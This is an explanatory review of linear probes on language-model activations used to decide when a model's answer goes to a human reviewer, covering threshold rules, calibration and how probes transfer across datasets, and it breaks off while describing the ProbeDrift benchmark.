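# Linear probes on language-model activations as triggers for deferring to a human, and their reliability when inputs or labels change

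## How a probe on a model's activations can decide when to ask a human

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and returns a score. A probe on a language model can estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong. The system around the model can then send the case to a person when the estimate is above a threshold, and return the model's answer otherwise. Researchers call withholding an answer abstention, and they call it deferral when the case then goes to a person or another system.

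Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds little more than one weighted sum per case. A common alternative, sampling ten answers and counting how many agree, takes about ten times the computation of generating one answer. Doctors at a hospital that uses a model to extract diagnoses from clinical notes cannot check every output, but they could check just a fraction if a probe's score picked out the wrong ones. Researchers disagree about how reliable such a score is when the notes, patients or labels differ from those used to build the probe.

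Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted them to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many points in a machine without affecting it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. No layer can hold more information about a picture than the layer before it, so they attribute the drop to the network rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. An accurate probe therefore shows that the information is present in that form, but not whether the network uses it.

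### Layers, tokens and weights

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of numbers per token, based on that token and the text before it. These vectors are the activations, also called hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a note of 500 tokens produces 16,000 vectors. A simple probe takes only one vector, so somebody has to choose which layer and token to use.

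Papers differ on which token's activations the probe reads. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use the last token of the input, so that the model can skip generating an answer when the probe's confidence is high. In one of their tests, probes on tokens from the first quarter of the question did hardly better than chance, and accuracy jumped near the end of the question. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, probe models that grade other models' answers, using the last token after the grader has written out its reasoning. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, mostly average the activations over all the tokens of the response.

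Call the chosen vector h. The logistic probe is then

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w has one weight for each number in h. The product w·h measures how far h lies along the direction w, the constant b shifts the midpoint, and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers call such a direction a truth direction when it separates true statements from false ones.

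To find w and b, the builders run the model over a few hundred or a few thousand cases, store h for each, and attach a label y: 1 if the model's answer was wrong, 0 if it was right. The labels come from an answer key, a clinician or an automatic scorer, and all of these make mistakes. The fitting procedure then looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖².

The sum grows quickly when p is near 0 or 1 and the true label is the opposite. The last term is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. It matters a good deal with activations because, with 4,096 weights and 800 examples, some choice of weights will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without the penalty, the optimiser keeps enlarging those weights, and every p drifts towards 0 or 1. With it, the weights stay small unless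 many examples support larger ones. The problem is also convex, so it has no false minima where the optimiser could get stuck, and two teams with the same data and the same λ get the same probe.

For example, in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) drew 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset modelled on the US medical licensing exam. They paired each question with its correct answer and with one wrong option, then fitted the probe on 400 of the questions, which gave 800 examples. They kept both versions of a question on the same side of the split so that the probe was never tested on a question used to fit it. They also fitted a probe on shuffled labels, which did no better than chance on new questions, so the real probe's success cannot come from the fitting procedure alone. Their sample size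 is typical, since Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough.

Builders choose the layer by trial and error, fitting one probe per layer and comparing the probes on cases not used for fitting. Ashok and May found that early layers did poorly and that the choice between middle and late layers depended on the task. Radharapu and colleagues picked the layer on separate validation data, so the choice didn't bias the test result. Mishra and colleagues tried every second layer on the test questions themselves and reported the best one. This inflates the result, though probably not by much, because in the median case eight layers were within the margin of error of the best.

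### What the score is a score of

The meaning of a probe's output depends on the labels it was trained on, and published probes use different labels. For deferral, the relevant label is whether the model's answer to the case is wrong. A probe trained on this label estimates the probability of error given the activations, which is the risk the system takes by answering. Radharapu and colleagues use the opposite label, which is 1 when the grader's verdict is correct.

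Mishra and colleagues instead give the model a question with a candidate answer and ask whether the answer is medically correct, so the probe scores statements that exam authors wrote, or rewordings of them. A system could feed the model's own answer back in as the candidate and treat a low score as a warning. But exam authors design wrong options to be plausible, and Mishra and colleagues do not establish how those options relate to the errors a model makes on its own.

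Other probes are meant to detect questions that have no answer. In the closest experiment, by Ashok and May, a probe predicts whether the model will answer or decline after reasoning about a question. On two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the probe was confident about roughly 15% and 44% of cases, and its predictions matched the model's behavior in over 90% of those. A model can also answer an answerable question wrongly, and the same paper's probes failed to predict from the question alone whether the model would choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test. Ashok and May attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge needed to recognize the error.

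A probe can also flag conversations as high-stakes. Its score reflects how much harm an error would do, not how likely an error is. A note about a chemotherapy dose is high-stakes even if the model gets such notes right 999 times in 1,000. The flag is still useful because the more harm an error would do, the lower the probability of error that justifies asking a human.

### When a review is cheaper than an answer

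The rule for setting the threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. For these machines, Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rejection rule and its tradeoff between errors and rejections.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 units, a review costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. Suppose too that the reviewer is always correct, which real clinicians are not. If the model has probability p of being wrong on a case, answering costs 20p on average and deferring costs 1. Deferring is cheaper when 20p > 1, that is, when p exceeds 0.05. In general the threshold is

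(cost of review − cost of a right answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer),

the ratio that *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives for Chow's rule. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, put it in terms of confidence: reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below t, here 0.95. If a high-stakes flag raises the cost of an error from 20 to 200, the threshold for that case drops to 0.005.

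Many hospitals would be reluctant to say how many hours of a doctor's time a missed diagnosis is worth. They can instead set a maximum error rate and minimize the number of reviews, or set a maximum number of reviews and minimize errors. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, with only the value of the threshold differing. The system defers when the expected loss of answering is above the threshold and answers when it is below, with at most a weighted coin toss for cases exactly on it.

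A threshold's performance is described by its coverage, the share of cases the system answers itself, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) plots the two against each other as the risk-coverage curve.

For example, a model might make 70 errors on 1,000 notes, with a probe that accurately estimates the probability of error. The probe assigns an error probability of 0.01 to 600 notes (6 errors), 0.03 to 200 (6 errors), 0.15 to 120 (18 errors) and 0.50 to 80 (40 errors). With the costs above, the possible policies compare as follows.

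| Defer when p exceeds | Reviews needed | Coverage | Errors that get through | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never defer | 0 | 100% | 70 | 7.0% | 1,400 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 92% | 30 | 3.3% | 680 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 80% | 12 | 1.5% | 440 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 520 |
| defer everything | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | none answered | 1,000 |

Chow's threshold has the lowest total cost in the table. The doctor reads 200 notes and finds 58 errors, while 12 errors go out in the 800 unread notes. Going from 80 reviews to 200 prevents 18 errors, about one for every seven extra reviews. The next 200 reviews prevent only 6, or one for every 33, which is too few to justify their cost, since the break-even rate here is one error per 20 reviews. Such diminishing returns are general. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the slope of the curve of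 errors against rejections equals the threshold.

All of this assumes that p is correct. *Abstaining Classification* objects that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case is on. If the probe scores a note at 0.50 when the true probability is 0.15, the doctor still sees it, as she should. If it scores a note at 0.03 when the true probability is 0.08, the note goes out unread. A single threshold also assumes that scores are equally trustworthy for all inputs, as the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject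 Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) observes. A hospital that uses one threshold for cardiology and dermatology is assuming that the probe's scores are equally reliable in both.

### Good ranking and good probabilities

Most papers on probes report how well the scores rank cases, usually as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly drawn wrong answer scores higher than a randomly drawn right one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe in the table has an AUROC of about 0.88.

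The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which Stacey and colleagues use, also depends only on the order of the scores. Remove the cases one by one, the most suspect first, track the average quality of the answers that remain, and take the area under that curve. Then

PRR = (area for the probe − area for random removal) / (area for perfect removal − area for random removal).

A PRR of 1 means the probe removes bad answers in the best possible order, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. Unlike AUROC, PRR works with graded quality scores, so it suits summaries and other long answers that can be partly right.

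A probe's scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequency of errors, so about one in ten notes scored near 0.10 should contain an error. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), cases are grouped by score, usually into ten bins of equal width. ECE is the average gap between the mean score and the observed error frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. The result depends somewhat on the bin width. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the mean of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the score and y is 1 if the note contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

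A probe can rank errors perfectly and still be useless at a fixed threshold. For example, a model might be wrong about one of ten notes. Probe A scores that note 0.95 and the other nine 0.65, while probe B scores it 0.04 and the others 0.01. Both rank the wrong answer highest, so both have an AUROC of 1 and a PRR of 1. But with the threshold at 0.05, probe A sends all ten notes to the doctor and probe B sends none. Their ECEs are 0.59 and 0.087, and their Brier scores are 0.38 and 0.092. Giving every note a score of 0.10 would provide no ranking, yet the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.090, better than either probe's. Probe B is more worrying than probe A because its ECE of 0.087 looks tolerable in a results table, even though the doctor never sees the only error.

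Real probes can also rank answers reasonably well while being poorly calibrated. The probes of Mishra and colleagues reached a mean AUROC of 0.775 over four models on exam-style text, but their mean ECE across those models and four writing styles was 0.341 before any correction. Rescaling the scores afterwards can correct part of this error, and fitting for calibration from the start apparently can too. Radharapu and colleagues minimise the Brier score directly, on data sets of over 10,000 examples each, and report ECEs between 0.018 and 0.075 for six models judging objective tasks like those in the fitting data. We can't tell from these results whether the loss or the tenfold larger data matters more. Radharapu and colleagues also warn that success at telling right answers from wrong ones does not imply good calibration, or the reverse.

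### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build the probe and the data it is applied to. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of activations h and labels y changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a hospital might fit its probe on notes from general wards and then use it in intensive care, where notes contain many ventilator settings. Activation vectors that were rare become common, but any given vector carries the same risk of error as before. The probe can still fail, because a straight-line fit may be poor in regions where it had few examples. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejection for ambiguity, where the classes overlap, from rejection for novelty, where the input resembles nothing in the training set. A logistic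 probe on its own can't detect novelty because its formula doesn't measure distance from the training data, so it can give a low score to a note unlike any it was trained on.

Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, while the cases within each class look the same as before. Builders often cause it by balancing their training data. Suppose they select ward notes so that the model is wrong on half of them, when it is wrong on 7% of notes across the ward. By Bayes' rule, a note that the probe scores at 0.50 then has a true risk of error of 7%, and a score of 0.05 corresponds to a risk of about 0.4%. The ranking of the notes stays the same. But a hospital that applied Chow's threshold, here 0.05, to the raw scores would review every note with a true risk above about 0.4%, and the unnecessary reviews would reduce its savings.

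Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, a new guideline might halve the recommended starting dose of a drug. Given the same note, the model produces the same activations and the same answer, but an answer that was right in January is wrong in March, and nothing in the input could reveal the change.

A probe's inputs are activations, however, and their relation to the labels can change even when the medical facts do not. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still do well when fitted and tested on the same dataset, but that directions fitted on one task largely fail to separate good answers from bad ones on another. They take this to mean that the information is still present but its relation to the hidden states has changed. If so, an apparent change in the text alone can be concept shift for the probe, which is much harder to repair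 than a wrong threshold.

### Three views of the trigger

One view is that activations carry a general warning signal, which a probe fitted once will also detect in new material. *Legible Failures* (2026) supports this view with evidence from outside medicine. A frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence, 0.100 on average across six models, in tests where a model must keep track of which details in a prompt belong together. The advantage held when the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of interfering material changed.

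Sceptics argue that a probe mostly learns patterns specific to its training dataset. Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and report that performance drops quickly when the test data no longer closely resemble the training data. They also note that much of the earlier optimism about probes is based on tests where the data changed only slightly.

A more practical camp accepts parts of both views and would use the probe as a first filter, refit it on local data, and follow it with other checks. Mishra and colleagues take a similar position. They consider probes viable for monitoring within a dataset but advise against moving one to a new corpus without retraining.

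People disagree partly about which input changes to expect, since a probe might still work when the writing style changes but fail when the source of the text does. They also disagree about what the probe needs to do. A ranked worklist can be useful even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but an automatic cut-off at 0.05 needs accurate ones. Errors in the labels used to fit or test a probe may also make it look better or worse than it is. Even a perfect trigger helps only if the clinician who receives the case handles it better than the model did.

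## The case that activations carry a warning signal that transfers

If a language model represents its own likely errors in much the same way across subjects, a hospital could fit a probe on exam questions and use it on discharge letters, which are harder to label. Evidence for such a shared signal goes back to 2022, and most of it comes from general-knowledge questions and short factual statements.

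### From knowing an answer to a truth direction

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a given question, which they called P(IK), short for "I know". To get labels, they sampled 30 answers per question and checked each one. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". Deferral needs labels like these, which are specific to one model, because another model may know different things. An extra output attached to the model could compute P(IK) at any token. It transferred only partly to new kinds of question, and its probabilities were less reliable there. Kadavath and colleagues also had the model write its confidence as a percentage. They hoped this version would transfer well with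 a few examples in the prompt, but they did not see large benefits.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, true and false statements instead of questions. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025), not a linear probe. They trained it on the models' activations for statements on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy on the unseen topic was well above chance, so the classifier had learned more than which statements in its training topics were true.

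Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got by with something much simpler. They averaged the activations h over a set of true statements and over a set of false ones, and subtracted:

d = mean(h over true statements) − mean(h over false statements).

A difference-of-means probe scores a new statement as d·h and requires no optimisation or penalty tuning. It transferred between sets of statements about as well as other kinds of probe, but its direction had more influence on the model's output in interventions. When Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations while the model processed a false statement, the model tended to treat the statement as true. Subtracting it made the model treat true statements as false. They took this as evidence that the model relies on the direction.

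Negation was an early problem for truth directions, and clinical notes are full of negated findings such as "no sign of pneumonia". A probe fitted on plain statements can fail, or even reverse, on statements that contain "not". Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that truth shows up along two directions, one that works the same way for all statements and one that flips when the statement is negative. Call them g and q. Going from false to true then moves the activations by g + q in plain statements and by g − q in negated ones. A difference-of-means probe fitted only on plain statements finds d = g + q, and on negated statements it separates true from false by

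(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖².

If g and q are equally long, the separation is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If q is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false. Fitting on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. On this account, the probes failed because the fitting data were one-sided, and the remedy is to vary the data in every way that the inputs will vary in use, though this only helps with variations that somebody anticipated.

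### Reading the activations before the answer

Ashok and May tested how much of a model's later behaviour their input-only probes can predict. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, normally writes an explanation before picking an answer. They fitted a linear probe at layer 18 to predict that answer, and skipped the explanation whenever the probe's confidence was above a threshold. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of confident predictions on validation cases were right. Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and reduced accuracy by no more than 1.4 points on any dataset.

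In a harder test, they fitted the probe and set its threshold for each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset using only other datasets. Computation fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 points on average. This shows that the probe transfers, but the larger reduction in computation is partly a concern, because it means the probe was often confident on unfamiliar data while accuracy fell by more than in the earlier test. The averages for the two tests cover different sets of datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

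These probes predict what the model will do, which is easier than predicting whether it will be right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) uses a probe to predict correctness. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 444 programming problems and stored the activations at the last token of each prompt. The label was whether the model's first program passed the unit tests, and about 40% of the programs did. A logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out problems, averaged over 50 random splits.

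A classifier given only the prompt's length reached an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. Part of the probe's success could therefore have come from length. To check, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and refitted the probe on the remainder. The AUROC was still 0.842.

Difficulty may explain more of the result than length does. The problems ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that only recognised hard problems would also score well. Such a probe would be good enough for a system given the same mix of problems, but much less useful for one given only hard problems. Di Cicco also used only one model and one benchmark, so the result shows that the warning is available early, but not whether it transfers.

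### Questions that the text cannot answer

The most direct evidence of transfer concerns a narrower target, whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In a hospital, an unanswerable question might ask for a patient's discharge dose when the note doesn't give one. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) compared a difference-of-means direction with logistic regression on four sets of questions, half of them unanswerable from the passage. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several tokens after the question. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most raised the odds of the reply "unanswerable", rather than the one that classified questions most accurately.

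The table gives macro-averaged F1, which weights answerable and unanswerable questions equally and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The figures for new datasets are averages over all twelve transfers between the four datasets, calculated from the individual scores that Lavi and colleagues report.

| Method | Tested on | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | same dataset | 86.5 | 87.8 |
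| Logistic regression | new dataset | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| Direction | same dataset | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Direction, old threshold | new dataset | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Direction, new threshold | new dataset | 81.8 | 79.2 |

With its old threshold, the direction beats logistic regression on new data by only 3 or 4 points. Most of the improvement comes from resetting the threshold using labelled cases from the new dataset. For example, on Llama-3, the direction fitted on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, flagged 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia articles, with the old threshold and 78.1% with a new one. The direction still ranked the questions well, but their scores had shifted relative to the old threshold.

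Lavi and colleagues did not set a new threshold for logistic regression, so these results don't show how much of its loss a new threshold would also have recovered.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026) report an even larger contrast in *You Only Pass Once*. They measured decision accuracy, the share of questions for which a method correctly judges whether the passage is sufficient. On Qwen2.5-7B, a difference-of-means direction scored 82.5% on the dataset it came from and 80.2% on others, a loss of 2.3 points. Two trained classifiers fell by 16.4 and 22.2 points, to 67.8% and 68.9% on the other datasets. Both did worse than asking the model whether the passage was sufficient, which scored 71.3%. Across four models, the direction lost between 2.1 and 3.4 points and the trained classifiers lost between 13.5 and 24.6.

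One of the losing classifiers was a neural network with millions of parameters that edits the activations at three layers (confusingly, Luo and colleagues call it "the probe"). The other was LoRA, which trains small corrections to the model's own weights. The result therefore supports reading activations over training the model to do the classification itself. Neither classifier was a logistic probe, so the result gives little evidence about how a difference of means compares with logistic regression.

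The threshold again explains part of the result. Luo and colleagues reset the direction's threshold to the median score on each target dataset but did not adjust the trained classifiers. The median needs no labels, but it works only because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. A hospital whose model is wrong on 7% of notes would send half of all notes to a doctor if it used the median. Most of the average gain came from MuSiQue. On SQuAD, directions from other datasets scored 83.7% to 85.2%, slightly below the 85.6% from asking the model.

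A direction can also become less accurate when the model changes. When Luo and colleagues edited the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to improve its reasoning, the direction's AUROC on an unfamiliar dataset fell from 0.919 to 0.836. They recovered 63% of the loss by training a small correction, without labels, to reconstruct the unedited activations. The loss was only 0.016 on the 7-billion-parameter version, but a hospital that changes its model should still recheck its probe.

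### Why two averages might transfer better

A difference-of-means direction may transfer because two averages determine all its parameters, which leaves the builder much less freedom than a logistic probe does. The number of parameters doesn't explain the transfer, since both methods have one for each activation value.

Logistic regression can put large weights on differences that are small but very consistent in the fitting data. Suppose that the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and that their means are μ₁ and μ₀. The best linear classifier for those data has the weights

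w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

while a difference-of-means probe uses μ₁ − μ₀ on its own. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ increases the weight on whatever varies little.

For example, suppose one activation value carries a general warning signal. It is 2 higher on average when the answer is wrong, with a standard deviation of 2. Another value, independent of the first, reflects a formatting quirk. It is only 0.2 higher on average for wrong answers, but its standard deviation is just 0.1. The optimal classifier gives the two values weights of 0.5 and 20, whereas the difference of means gives them weights of 2 and 0.2. On the fitting data, the classifier has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the difference of means. On a new dataset where the quirk is unrelated to errors and its standard deviation is ten times as large, the classifier's AUROC drops to 0.51, barely above chance, while the difference of means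 stays at 0.76.

An L2 penalty would shrink the weight of 20. But builders usually choose its strength using held-out cases from the same dataset, where the quirk is still useful, so they have little reason to shrink the weight enough.

The difference of means includes any incidental difference between right and wrong answers, however large. If the formatting value were 5 higher for wrong answers, the difference would include all 5, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that share a template and differ in as little as a qualifier, such as "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" and "the film *Casino Royale*". Directions computed from these pairs had more effect on how often Qwen3-4B declined to answer than directions computed from unrelated sets of questions.

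Luo and colleagues had the same problem in a test where they made questions unanswerable by removing text and inserting unrelated text. A difference-of-means direction detected the change by layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.905. They think layer 11 is too early for the model to have judged whether the context was sufficient, and attribute the result to surface traces of the editing.

### One warning signal or several

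A deferral system has to catch several kinds of problems, and a direction that transfers between sets of reading questions might still miss other kinds. Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model cannot know, and harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge was 0.16. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the overlap is probably real, but it is small. A probe along one direction picks up only 16% of a shift along the other. They fitted and tested their directions on questions built in the same way, and they say that transfer to other data remains untested.

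Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on other kinds of unanswerable question. On SelfAware, which includes matters of opinion and unsolved scientific problems, F1 was between 71% and 79% after they reset the threshold. On CREPE, a set of questions with false assumptions, it was only 59% to 62%. Questions with false assumptions are common in medicine. For example, a doctor might ask when a patient stopped taking a drug that the patient never took.

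Evidence from models that process images is somewhat broader. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) built probes that detect when a model has misread text in a picture, such as a speed limit on a road sign. Across four artificial datasets that imitate different causes of uncertainty, the decision to answer or abstain was right 82.5% of the time on average. Yao and colleagues see this as a sign of a general representation of uncertainty. But their probes were neural networks, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe could read that representation.

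### Information that the model uses

The case for transfer would be stronger if the model used the signal that the probe detects, because a representation that guides behaviour on many subjects presumably has to mean roughly the same thing in each. Researchers test whether the model uses the signal by changing the activations and observing the output.

Lavi and colleagues found that adding the unanswerability direction at twice its normalised length made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, while subtracting it reduced this to 19.4%. The direction clearly controls abstention, but adding it also made the models abstain on 95.2% of answerable questions. The experiment doesn't show that the models normally set their activations along this direction by checking the passage.

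Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied what normally determines whether a model abstains. They recorded the confidence of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

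Kumaran and colleagues tested causation in Gemma 3 27B because they could change its activations. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favored its best answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored that answer only weakly, then computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so this direction could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding the direction to the model's activations or subtracting it on 500 other questions moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

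The 67% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gemma picked the option with the highest probability, and abstaining was one of the options, so shifting probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same thing as answering more often. The evidence from GPT-4o avoids this problem because the first round had no option to abstain, but it is correlational. Together, the two experiments make a reasonable case that confidence influences abstention.

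Gemma's confidence tracked its errors poorly on these questions. Linear probes on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in the model's output confidence. But the activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the confidence itself. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's abstention follows its confidence, not any privileged access to whether the answer is correct. A hospital that used such a probe would learn when the model was unsure, but would still miss most cases where the model was confidently wrong.

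For deferral, information that the model fails to use can be even more valuable. Lavi and colleagues instructed Llama-3 to say so when a passage did not contain the answer. On RepLiQA, whose passages describe invented people and places, it did so for 41.9% of the unanswerable questions. The direction, fitted on other RepLiQA questions and read from the model's activations under the same instruction, flagged 96.1% of the unanswerable questions. The model had therefore represented the problem in many of the cases where it answered anyway, and an outside trigger could have sent those to a human.

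These results suggest that probes work better when the sign of trouble is in the input, such as a passage that lacks the answer or a programming problem too hard for a small model, than when the model has learned a wrong fact. A question about who won an award in 2010 looks much the same whether or not the model has learned the right name, which would explain both Gemma's 0.59 and the failure of Ashok and May's probes to predict wrong multiple-choice answers. The distinction isn't sharp, since P(IK) had some success at predicting factual knowledge. But if it holds in medicine, a probe should be better at detecting that a note omits a dose than that the model has learned the wrong one.

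## The case that probes learn the dataset they were trained on

Much of the evidence for transfer comes from probes that detect unanswerable questions. Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct have done much worse on new tasks. Sceptics conclude that these probes mostly learn cues that accompany errors in one dataset, such as a topic, an answer format or a type of hard question, and that these cues don't predict errors elsewhere.

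### Early failures

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and tested the classifiers on statements with negations. Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). A negation reverses a statement's truth value but changes little else, so a classifier that had learned truth should have remained accurate. Bürger's two directions can explain this failure only after the fact.

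*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) tested probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets. Probes trained on one dataset generally failed on the others, where they rarely beat methods that need no training. CH-Wang and colleagues (2024) combined several probes into an ensemble, but it also often failed to transfer, even when they trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third.

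### Directions that differ between tasks

Azizian and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in the probes' weights. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven datasets and another language model grade the answers. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic probe on the last layer's activations at the token that ends the answer, then tested it on the other six. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts, worked on one another's data. Probes for biology questions and for arithmetic mostly worked only on the datasets they were trained on. Results were similar for two other models, an earlier layer and a neighbouring token.

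They then measured the angle between the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To see what a given cosine implies, suppose that the activations are normally distributed and scatter equally in every direction. If a borrowed probe has cosine c with the new dataset's own probe, its AUROC there is

Φ(c · Φ⁻¹(A)),

where A is the AUROC of the dataset's own probe and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A at 0.85, the borrowed probe scores 0.77 at a cosine of 0.7, 0.70 at 0.5, and 0.58 at 0.2.

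Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair exceeded 0.7. Even 0.3 is far above the level of random directions, so "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong, although two probes at 0.3 share too little to be useful. Pairs with higher cosines also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues treat the angles as the cause of the transfer losses, but that correlation explains only about 35% of the variation.

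Next they fitted sparse probes, which replace the L2 penalty with one on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so each probe uses only a short list of activation values. The sparse probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones on their own datasets. The lists for TriviaQA and Natural Questions overlapped by more than 30%, but most pairs overlapped by less than 15%. The low overlap may overstate how much the probes differ, because when several activation values carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Two probes can therefore rely on the same information and still have few values in common.

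A builder might hope that training on many tasks would teach a probe what they have in common. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever task they left out. They then made the test easier by keeping the six separate directions w₁ to w₆ and using labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of them,

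w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆.

If the new task's direction were a combination of the six old ones, this procedure would find it. The resulting probe still did worse than one fitted to the seventh task without that restriction, so part of the direction needed for the seventh task could not be made by combining the other six.

They also tried a mixture of probes, in which 16 small neural networks each score the activations and a gate selects which to rely on for each input. On a new task, the mixture did no better than one linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when they tuned its settings on the test task. This is probably because the gate can only select among its networks, and none of them was trained on the new task's errors. But when they trained a single linear probe on all seven tasks, it performed almost as well as the seven specialised probes. One probe can apparently serve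 several tasks if its builders have labels from all of them.

### ProbeDrift and its five levels of shift

Such results are hard to compare across papers because each team picks its own datasets. Stacey and colleagues found that no two earlier papers tested probes on the same combination of new datasets, and that 54% of them covered only one kind of shift. Nearly half left out a strong baseline based on the model's output probabilities, so readers couldn't tell whether the probe was worth training.

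Their benchmark, ProbeDrift, always uses 1,800 training examples and varies where they come from. Three of its six test sets have answers of about two words on average: SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. The other three average 37.5 words. Two of these, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, consist of news summaries, and PubMedQA consists of answers to biomedical research questions. For a question-answering test set, the training data come from one of five sources:

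- the test set's own training data
- nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each
- MedQUAD, a set of medical questions
- three sets of summaries
- SamSum, a single set of summarised chats

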